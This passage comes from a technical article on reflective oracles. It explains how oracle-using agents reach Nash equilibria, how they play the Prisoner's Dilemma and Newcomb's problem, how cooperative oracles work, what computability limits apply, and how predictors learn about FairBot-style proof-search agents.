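where flip(r) returns 1 with probability r. The agent is simply A() = O(E, 1/2).

The agent maximises its expected utility exactly when O is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). To prove this, let U₀ and U₁ be the expected utilities of the two actions.

1. E returns 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2. This is above 1/2 if U₁ is greater than U₀, below 1/2 if U₁ is less, and exactly 1/2 if they are equal.
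2. To maximise expected utility, A must return 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. In the third case it may do either, or choose at random.
3. Since A returns O(E, 1/2), these are the same requirements that reflectivity places on the oracle's answer to (E, 1/2).

For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and utility is the number of dollars divided by 20. E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle answers 0, and the agent gets $20.

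With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on. A single query settles each comparison, even in a tie. Wyeth and colleagues note that estimating each action's utility by binary search and taking the highest does not deal with ties, since no finite precision can establish that two numbers are equal.

### Why several such agents play a Nash equilibrium

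Suppose the world contains n of these agents. For agent i, the program Wᵢ(a) sets agent i's action to a and runs the other agents to get theirs. Each agent has its own machine Eᵢ and returns O(Eᵢ, 1/2). The definitions are circular, because E₁ runs agent 2, which calls the oracle on E₂, which runs agent 1. But each agent halts after one oracle call, so there is no infinite regress.

Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i returns 1. These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on all the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2), because by the result for one agent, reflectivity on (Eᵢ, 1/2) means that agent i makes a best response to the others. Every Nash equilibrium also comes from some reflective oracle. We fix the answers to the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2) at the equilibrium probabilities, and by the stronger existence theorem we can extend these answers to a reflective oracle.

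In Matching Pennies, the first player wins $1 if the coins match, and the second wins $1 if they differ. Let 1 stand for heads, and let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads.

| | Expected win from heads | Expected win from tails | Probability that Eᵢ returns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | s₂ | 1 − s₂ | s₂ |
| Second player | 1 − s₁ | s₁ | 1 − s₁ |

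Suppose s₂ were 0.6. The first player would then choose heads with certainty, based on the oracle's answer, so s₁ would be 1. E₂ would return 1 with probability 0, so the second player would always choose tails and s₂ would be 0, which contradicts the assumption. The only consistent solution is s₁ = s₂ = 1/2, where each player wins 50 cents on average. The game is a liar machine divided between two players, since the first tries to copy the second and the second tries to do the opposite of the first.

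If both players instead win $1 when the coins match, the game is like the machine T. Both can choose heads, both can choose tails, or both can choose at random, and the oracle determines which of these happens.

So far, the players have known each other's code. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a method that a predictor can use without the code, for machines that output a sequence of bits. The predictor gives each possible source an initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the source's shortest description. The best predictor of this kind needs more power than the machines it predicts if they use any deterministic oracle, but with a reflective oracle it is one of those machines. If the true source has a 100-bit description, the predictor's total log loss (the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to what happened) is at most 100 bits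 above that of a predictor that knew the source from the start.

Wyeth and colleagues apply a similar method to games that repeat forever. Each player initially assigns some probability to every strategy the others could follow that a machine with the oracle can compute, and always makes a best response to its current beliefs. In the long run, the players come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

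### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Let action 1 be cooperation, and let utility be dollars divided by 3. If the opponent cooperates with probability s, cooperating yields 2s dollars on average and defecting yields 3s + (1 − s) = 2s + 1. Defecting is always worth $1 more, so E returns 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. Every reflective oracle therefore answers 0, and both players defect and get $1 each, whereas two FairBots would get $2 each.

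The players with the oracle predict each other correctly. Each can ask the oracle about the other and learn that it never cooperates. They do worse than FairBots because they follow causal decision theory, which compares actions by what they cause. W(1) and W(0) differ in what the agent itself does, but the opponent's action is the same in both, even if the opponent is an exact copy. FairBot cooperates when it learns that its opponent will, without comparing payoffs, whereas the causal agent would take the $3.

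The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Omega predicts the causal agent by running it. W(a) changes which boxes the agent takes but not the result of Omega's run, so two-boxing always pays $1,000 more. The agent takes both boxes, and Omega correctly leaves the opaque box empty. With the same Omega, the payoff-searching agent gets $1,000,000, because its proofs treat both runs of its code as having the same result.

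*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles for its most general agents, but these agents evaluate their actions using evidential decision theory. They predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, and judge each action by what they would expect if they learned that they had taken it.

In one of their examples, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. With the payoffs above, cooperating is the better choice for an agent that assigns more than 50% probability to facing a copy. If that probability starts at 30%, both agents defect at first. But they always make the same move, and each round of identical moves is further evidence that they are copies. If the probability passes 50%, they cooperate from then on.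 It may never pass 50% if the agents think an unrelated opponent is also quite likely to defect forever.

### Choosing a better equilibrium

A machine can also use the oracle to behave somewhat like FairBot, by matching its opponent's probability of cooperating without running the opponent. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit, and asks the oracle questions until it is clear whether the opponent's probability is higher than that number. If it is, the machine cooperates. When two such machines play each other, reflectivity allows any shared probability from 0 to 1, whereas Löb's theorem makes two FairBots cooperate.

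*Cooperative oracles* are reflective oracles that settle such cases by picking a Pareto-optimal solution. Each machine has a utility function, and a solution is Pareto-optimal if no other consistent solution would raise one machine's utility without lowering another's. With such an oracle, the two machines above cooperate with certainty. Scott Garrabrant proposed cooperative oracles in *cooperative oracles introduction* (2017), based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

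The oracle must still answer correctly about what the machines do, so it can only select among consistent solutions. It cannot make the causal agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they defect with every reflective oracle.

*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* lets each player specify which outcomes it accepts as non-exploitative. Each player must have an acceptable response to whatever the others do, and these responses must satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem guarantees at least one outcome that everyone accepts, and the procedure picks a Pareto-optimal one.

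In one example, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. With the payoffs above, that would give it $2.10 and the other player $1.80. For every dollar less than $2.10 that it gets, it insists that the other player get at least 10 cents less than $1.80. The best outcome that both accept is for each to cooperate with probability 23/30, or about 77%. Each then gets about $1.77, which is less than the $2 from full cooperation but much more than the $1 from mutual defection.

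The procedure doesn't always determine the outcome. If one player always cooperates and the other accepts any outcome in which it cooperates no more than its opponent, every outcome they both accept is Pareto optimal, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

Another problem is that for every machine with a utility function, there is another with the opposite one, so every outcome is Pareto optimal if we count all machines. A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series therefore counts only the players whose actions affect the game. If a third party's utility is higher when two prisoners defect, but it can't affect them, the oracle doesn't count its utility function. But a commenter pointed out that this rule fails if the third party must choose which prisoner gets a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰. The prisoners' payoffs then depend on the third party, so its utility function counts in full. Garrabrant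 agreed and had no solution.

*Reflective oracles and superationality* instead changes how the agents choose. Its first agent uses the oracle to estimate what both players will do. If both would gain from a small joint change, it shifts its own probabilities slightly in that direction. The oracle's answers are then consistent only when almost no such improvement is left, so two of these agents reach a nearly Pareto-optimal outcome. But the agent also cooperates with DefectBot. A second version avoids this by defecting when it expects less than it could guarantee for itself. Versions that demand more do better against some opponents, but two agents with incompatible demands both defect.

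*Distributed Cooperation* gives a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal solution in a finite game. It divides the possible outcomes into small cells, and the players take turns ruling out the cells they like least until one is left. A commenter found that this can miss very large improvements. Suppose the procedure settles on a cell whose midpoint gives three players payoffs of 2, 2 and 3. The midpoint of another cell might give them 100, 100 and 2.9999999, which is not a Pareto improvement because the third player loses slightly. But an outcome very close to that midpoint might give them 100, 100 and 3. Making the cells smaller doesn't guarantee that the procedure finds it.

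The work on cooperative oracles began as an attempt to find a better agent than one called NicerBot, or to prove that none exists. The better agent would cooperate with itself whichever reflective oracle it used, and no opponent could exploit it even slightly on average. FairBot meets both conditions using proofs. In a later comment, Garrabrant reported no plans to return to cooperative oracles.

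## How strong a reflective oracle is, and what it cannot say about a proof search

The original definition of a reflective oracle covers only machines that halt with probability 1. An unlimited proof search may never halt, so a predictor that queries the oracle about FairBot needs a wider definition.

### Machines that may not halt

Suppose a machine M returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the definition to such machines with two conditions:

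- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

The oracle must therefore answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5. Neither condition applies from 0.3 to 0.5, where Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, let the oracle randomise. Wyeth and colleagues are stricter and require a single number q for each machine, such that the oracle always answers 1 if p is below q and 0 if p is above it. For M, q can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

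A predictor that uses binary search to estimate how often M returns 1 will find q. If q is 0.45, the oracle answers as if M returned 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.55. It has assigned 0.15 of the missing 0.2 to the output 1 and 0.05 to the output 0. If machines have more than two possible outputs, each output has its own q, and these must add up to 1.

For a machine that never halts, all of the probability is missing, so q can be anything from 0 to 1. Two such machines can have different values of q even if they behave identically.

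### A search that converges to a reflective oracle

The first proof that reflective oracles exist used a fixed-point theorem and gave no general way to find an oracle's answers. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it looked as if the answers might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and colleagues then proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to its answers, without indicating when they have converged. Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to their stricter definition and to more than two outputs.

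The program numbers all possible queries 1, 2, 3 and so on. A candidate at level k lists, for each of the first k queries, the probability that the oracle answers 1, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). The program searches as follows:

1. It runs the machines in the first k queries for at most k steps each, using the candidate's probabilities whenever a machine calls the oracle. A run stops without an output if it calls the oracle on a query that isn't on the list.
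2. It rejects the candidate if these runs already break one of the conditions, for example if a machine returns 1 with probability above p but the candidate's answer to (M, p) isn't certain to be 1.
3. If the candidate passes, the program looks for a level k + 1 candidate that also passes and whose probabilities differ from the old ones by at most 2^(−k−1).
4. If there is none, it goes back a level and tries another candidate.

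Rounding could make the program wrongly reject a candidate. To prevent this, each oracle call in step 1 returns 1 with slightly less than the listed probability and 0 with slightly less than the remaining probability; otherwise, the run stops without an output. The runs therefore never overestimate how often a machine returns 1 or 0. Rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives candidates that pass at every level, so the search never runs out of candidates.

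Each level has finitely many candidates, so the program changes its choice there only finitely often. Its final choices converge to a reflective oracle. But a choice may reach a dead end only at a much higher level, so the program can never verify that a choice is final. The program is also extremely slow, since level 10 alone has 1,025^10, or about 10^30, candidates.

The liar machine L, which asks the oracle about itself and returns the opposite answer, shows how the test works. Suppose (L, 1/2) is among the first ten queries and L finishes within ten steps. If a level 10 candidate lists 513/1,024 for this query, L returns 0 with probability 513/1,024 − 1/2,048, which is just above 1/2. The oracle would then have to answer 0 with certainty, so the program rejects the candidate. It rejects every value except 1/2 in the same way.

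A predictor with a halting oracle can compute the answer probabilities of this reflective oracle to any precision. It repeatedly asks whether the program's later guesses will ever differ from each other by more than a given amount, and stops when the answer is no. An ordinary program cannot do this for any reflective oracle. If it could, a machine could compute the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite.

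### Consistent guessing

The consistent guessing problem, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named, is easier than the halting problem. The input is a program that returns 1, returns 0 or never halts. The guess must be 0 or 1, and it must match the program's output if there is one.

A reflective oracle solves this problem. For each program M, we query the oracle on (M, 1/2) once and record the answer, which is certain to be correct if M halts.

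Consistent guessing turns out to be closely related to PA. A complete consistent extension of PA is a set of sentences that contains the axioms of PA, includes either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ, and has no contradiction. Computability theorists call the degree of computing power of such a set a PA degree. Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare (2010), in *Π⁰₁ Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination*, give several equivalent descriptions of these degrees, and one of them amounts to consistent guessing. We can convert each problem into the other:

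- **From an extension to guesses.** Guess 1 if the extension contains the sentence "M returns 1", and 0 if not. If M returns a value, PA proves which one, so the guess is right.
- **From guesses to an extension.** Go through the sentences in order. For each φ, write a program that looks for a contradiction in PA together with the sentences chosen so far, once with φ added and once with ¬φ added. The program returns 0 if it first finds a contradiction with φ, and 1 if it first finds one with ¬φ. Add φ if the guess about this program is 1, and ¬φ if it is 0. At most one of the two can lead to a contradiction, and the guess avoids it.

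The extension doesn't have to be true, and may contain the false sentence □⊥.

### Why a guesser need not solve the halting problem

We number the programs and write the guesses for the first n of them as a string of n digits. We discard the string if, within n steps, one of these programs returns a digit that differs from the guess for it. The remaining strings form an infinite tree, where longer strings branch from the shorter ones they start with. The infinite paths through this tree are exactly the consistent guessers.

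Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved the low basis theorem in 1972. It applies to any infinite tree of such strings if a program can check which strings belong to it. According to the theorem, at least one path through the tree is low, which means that an ordinary halting oracle can determine whether any program that consults the path halts. The proof in Diamondstone and colleagues uses a halting oracle to cut the tree down:

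1. Take the first program that consults an oracle. Use the halting oracle to find out whether the tree contains arbitrarily long strings on which this program has not halted yet, after as many steps as the string has digits.
2. If it does, keep only those strings. The program then runs forever on every remaining path.
3. If it doesn't, keep the whole tree. The program then halts on every path.
4. Do the same for the next program, and so on.

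At least one path survives all of these steps, and the halting oracle has determined for every program whether it halts on that path.

A low guesser cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, an ordinary halting oracle could determine whether programs with a halting oracle halt, and no oracle can do this for programs that use it. So no single method can turn every consistent guesser into a halting oracle.

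The same theorem applies to reflective oracles, because the candidates that pass the test in the limit-computable search also form a tree of this kind. Some reflective oracle is therefore low. A predictor with a halting oracle can compute that reflective oracle's answers. It can also determine whether any given machine that uses the reflective oracle returns 1 with probability above p, even if the machine may run forever.

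Leike and colleagues proved more directly that no method turns every reflective oracle into a halting oracle. Suppose a machine could use their limit-computable reflective oracle O to solve the halting problem. Another machine T could then compute O's answer to the query (T, 1/2) to within 1/3 and return the opposite. T always halts and returns the same digit, so O must answer this query with certainty. An error of up to 1/3 is small enough to tell the two possible answers apart, so T returns the opposite of O's answer, which contradicts the assumption that O is reflective.

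### Some reflective oracles are much stronger

A reflective oracle can give either answer about a machine that never halts, so its answers can contain extra information. For each program number n, let Nₙ be a machine that loops forever and has n written in its code. Let the oracle answer 1 to (Nₙ, 1/2) if program n halts, and 0 if it doesn't. A theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues lets us fix these answers in advance and choose the rest so that the whole oracle is reflective. A machine with this oracle can then solve the halting problem with one query per program.

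The same trick can store the answers of a second-level oracle, or any other infinite list of yes-or-no answers. Wyeth and colleagues use it to show that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. But a predictor given only the fact that its oracle is reflective cannot distinguish the informative answers from the arbitrary ones.

Diamondstone and colleagues state this limit as a theorem: if no ordinary program can compute a set of numbers, then some consistent guesser cannot compute it either. So if every consistent guesser can answer an infinite list of questions with fixed answers, an ordinary program can too. Being a consistent guesser guarantees an advantage over ordinary programs only when several answers are acceptable.

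With any reflective oracle, a machine can sample from every probability distribution over sequences that an ordinary program can compute. Wyeth and colleagues ask whether there are any other distributions that a machine can sample from with every reflective oracle. The proof of the theorem about guessers also seems to work for the tree of candidate oracles, which would mean there are no others.

### Asking about a proof search

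Neither Leike and colleagues nor Wyeth and colleagues discuss what happens when a predictor queries a reflective oracle about a proof search. The derivation here is not theirs, but it uses only their definition of the oracle.

If the search has a length limit, a reflective oracle can predict its result exactly. A machine that checks every PA proof of at most N symbols always halts, returning 1 if it finds a proof of φ and 0 if it doesn't. One query to the oracle therefore determines the machine's output, even when N is 10^100.

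Now let K be a machine that looks for a contradiction in PA with no length limit, and returns 1 if it finds one. If PA is consistent, K never halts, and a reflective oracle can give any answer about it. The oracle may always answer 1 to (K, 0.999), as if K were almost certain to find a contradiction. The predictor can't detect the mistake by running K, because K keeps searching forever.

The oracle can err only by answering 1 when K never finds a contradiction. If K did find one, the oracle would have to answer 1 to (K, 1/2) every time. A single answer of 0 therefore shows that PA is consistent, but an answer of 1 leaves open whether it is.

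The predictor could try to expose an inconsistency in the oracle's answers by asking how long the contradiction is. For each n, let Kₙ be a machine that runs the same search and returns 1 if the first contradiction it finds has more than n symbols, and 0 if not. None of these machines halts either, so the oracle may answer 1 about all of them. These answers are consistent with searches limited to n symbols, which correctly find nothing. However large n is, the predictor finds only that the contradiction seems to be longer. Similarly, a complete extension of PA that contains □⊥ contains the sentence "some number codes a contradiction" and, for each particular number, the sentence that this number doesn't.

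FairBot's game against DefectBot has the same problem. FairBot, written as a program that returns 1 for cooperation, searches forever, so the oracle may answer that it cooperates. A predictor makes the same mistake if it trusts PA together with □⊥.

| FairBot's search | True action | Halting oracle's prediction | Reflective oracle's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of at most k symbols, any opponent | Cooperates or defects | Correct | Correct |
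| All proofs, against FairBot | Cooperates | Correct | Correct |
| All proofs, against DefectBot | Defects | Correct | May be either |

The prediction is correct when FairBot plays FairBot, because Löb's theorem guarantees that the search finds a proof and halts.

The predictor can fix the DefectBot case by asking the oracle about a machine that searches PA+1 for a proof of either action. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so this machine halts and the oracle's answer about it is exact. But the predictor doesn't need an oracle for this search, since it could run the machine itself.

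The fix also fails for some opponents. Suppose X_M cooperates if and only if the program M halts. FairBot's action against X_M then shows whether M halts. A method that could predict FairBot against every X_M, given any reflective oracle, would therefore let every reflective oracle solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The arbitrary answers can also harm an agent that relies on them. Suppose FairBot asks a reflective oracle whether its proof search succeeds, instead of running the search, and cooperates if the answer is 1. It now always reaches a decision, but with some reflective oracles it cooperates with DefectBot, so opponents can exploit it. A payoff-searching agent in Newcomb's problem might first ask whether PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If PA is sound and Omega runs the agent, no such proof exists. But the oracle may answer that one does, and the agent then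 takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

### Predictors that learn from behaviour

A predictor can also start without an agent's code and learn from what the agent does. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat the same game forever come close to playing a Nash equilibrium if each assigns positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use. This positive probability is called a grain of truth.

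It is hard to find a large set of strategies that makes this possible, because each player's best response to its beliefs must itself be in the set that the others consider. Leike and colleagues give a small example in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each round t, the set contains a strategy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The set also contains a strategy that defects only in response to a defection. A best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. This is no longer true if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

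Reflective oracles allow a much larger set, containing every strategy that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute. A program can list all machines, but it can't pick out those that always choose an action. Because the oracle fills in any probability a machine leaves missing, every machine on the list counts as a strategy. A player can then combine them all into a weighted mixture, and a machine with the same oracle can compute both such a mixture and a best response to it.

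The 2025 theorem of Wyeth and colleagues about such best-responding players in repeated games has three further conditions:

- The players repeat one computable game forever, and each knows its own payoffs.
- Everyone sees all the moves after each round.
- Each player has independent beliefs about the others, based on the mixture.

For every ε > 0, with probability 1, the players then eventually play almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players don't need to know that the others also learn in this way, although the 2016 paper stated that they do. Wyeth and colleagues also point out that the earlier paper didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem.

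The theorem seems to conflict with a result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. They considered games such as Matching Pennies with a small random change to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so a rational player doesn't randomise, and an opponent who can predict its action can exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The oracle also affects the exact values of the actions, through the probability it assigns to machines that may not halt. It can therefore make two actions exactly equal in value, so that the players do randomise.

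### When the players don't know the game

Players who don't know the game they are in may never learn to play well. Leike and colleagues give an example with Matching Pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Each could do better but believes that any change of strategy would very probably earn it nothing forever. Neither tests this belief, so they don't approach an equilibrium.

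Thompson sampling avoids this problem by making players explore. A player picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs. It follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, updates its beliefs and picks again. If all the players do this, the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches 1 in every computable game. They don't need to know at the start that there are other players. In the version by Wyeth and colleagues, the initial probabilities must add up to exactly 1, and a machine with the oracle must be able to compute them.

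With a limit-computable reflective oracle, all of these strategies are limit-computable. This is better than for AIXI, an idealised agent that takes the best action according to a mixture of computable environments. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although approximations within ε of its performance are.

All players must share the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify when modeling people, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

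### Learning to predict FairBot

None of these theorems is about unlimited proof searches, but we can work out how well a learning predictor would predict FairBot. If FairBot plays DefectBot in every round, it always defects. The predictor soon learns this, whatever the oracle would answer about FairBot's code, because the predictor considers every machine, including one that always defects.

In a harder test, FairBot plays X_M for each program M in a numbered list, and the predictor guesses each move before seeing it. The moves then encode which programs halt. If the predictor's oracle is limit-computable, no machine with that oracle can produce this sequence of moves, so the predictor has no grain of truth.

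The predictor still does well. If we know n and how many of the first n programs halt, we can run all n programs side by side until that many have halted, which tells us all n of FairBot's moves. The two numbers take about 2 log₂ n bits to write down, so if the predictor weights machines by the length of their shortest descriptions, its total log loss over n matches is not much more than 2 log₂ n bits.

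Over 1,000,000 matches, the predictor loses at most about 40 bits, plus a constant and a small overhead for separating the numbers. It loses at least one bit each time it gives FairBot's actual move a probability of 1/2 or less, so this happens at most about 40 times in those matches, plus an allowance for the extra bits. But it never stops happening. If it did, a machine with the oracle could use the predictor to work out every later move, and so solve the halting problem.

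### Predicting a universe that contains the predictor

Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to their self-predicting agents, whose hypotheses are about whole universes, including the agent and everything around it. To give such an agent a grain of truth, they use a reflective universal inductor, a predictor with a reflective oracle. It considers a wide class of universes, including all the computable ones, and gives simpler ones more weight. The reflective oracle allows the universes to contain other agents that make predictions in the same way.

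If two agents are similar, a single short program can describe much of both. Universes with similar agents therefore have shorter descriptions and receive more weight, so the agent expects others to resemble it to some extent before it has seen any evidence.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, to within any ε. In such an equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, and it can include cooperation that a Nash equilibrium rules out. The result requires a grain of truth, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to predict a sequence such as FairBot's moves against every X_M.

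### Reflective oracles that a program can compute

A program can compute a reflective oracle's answers if we limit which machines the oracle covers, but limiting it to polynomial-time machines is not enough. Suppose the oracle had to be right about all of those machines. We could then write a machine that simulates a program for n steps. If the program hasn't halted, the machine asks the oracle what it would return with a limit of 2^n steps, and returns that answer. Each machine in this chain does little work, but the limit grows so fast that the chain reaches the end of any run that halts. The oracle would therefore have to be right about every program that halts. That would make it a consistent guesser, which no program can compute.

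The solution is to give every machine the same limit of C steps, including the steps it needs to write down its queries. A machine that runs out of time counts as returning 0. There are then only finitely many queries, and no machine makes more than C calls. Under these conditions, Fallenstein and colleagues get the oracle's answers from a Nash equilibrium of a finite game, which a program can find.

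Such an oracle can settle proof searches that would take far longer than C steps. Suppose an alphabet has 50 symbols, including a blank, and a machine writes N symbols at random and returns 1 if they form a proof of φ. The machine returns 1 with probability at least 50^(−N) if φ has a proof of at most N symbols, and never returns 1 otherwise. A single query with p equal to half of 50^(−N) therefore determines whether there is such a proof. For N = 100, p is about 10^(−170), but the machine only has to write and check 100 symbols. The oracle can predict FairBot_k in this way, whether or not its search succeeds, as long as C is large enough, although computing the oracle's answers is hard.

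A chain of queries can also carry out a long computation that needs little memory. Each machine does a few steps, passes the memory contents to the next machine through a query, and returns the oracle's answer. If the computation halts, its result passes back along the chain. If it loops forever, the chain of queries loops too, and several answers are again consistent. A search that tries all strings of at most N symbols in order never loops, so the oracle's answer about it is exact.
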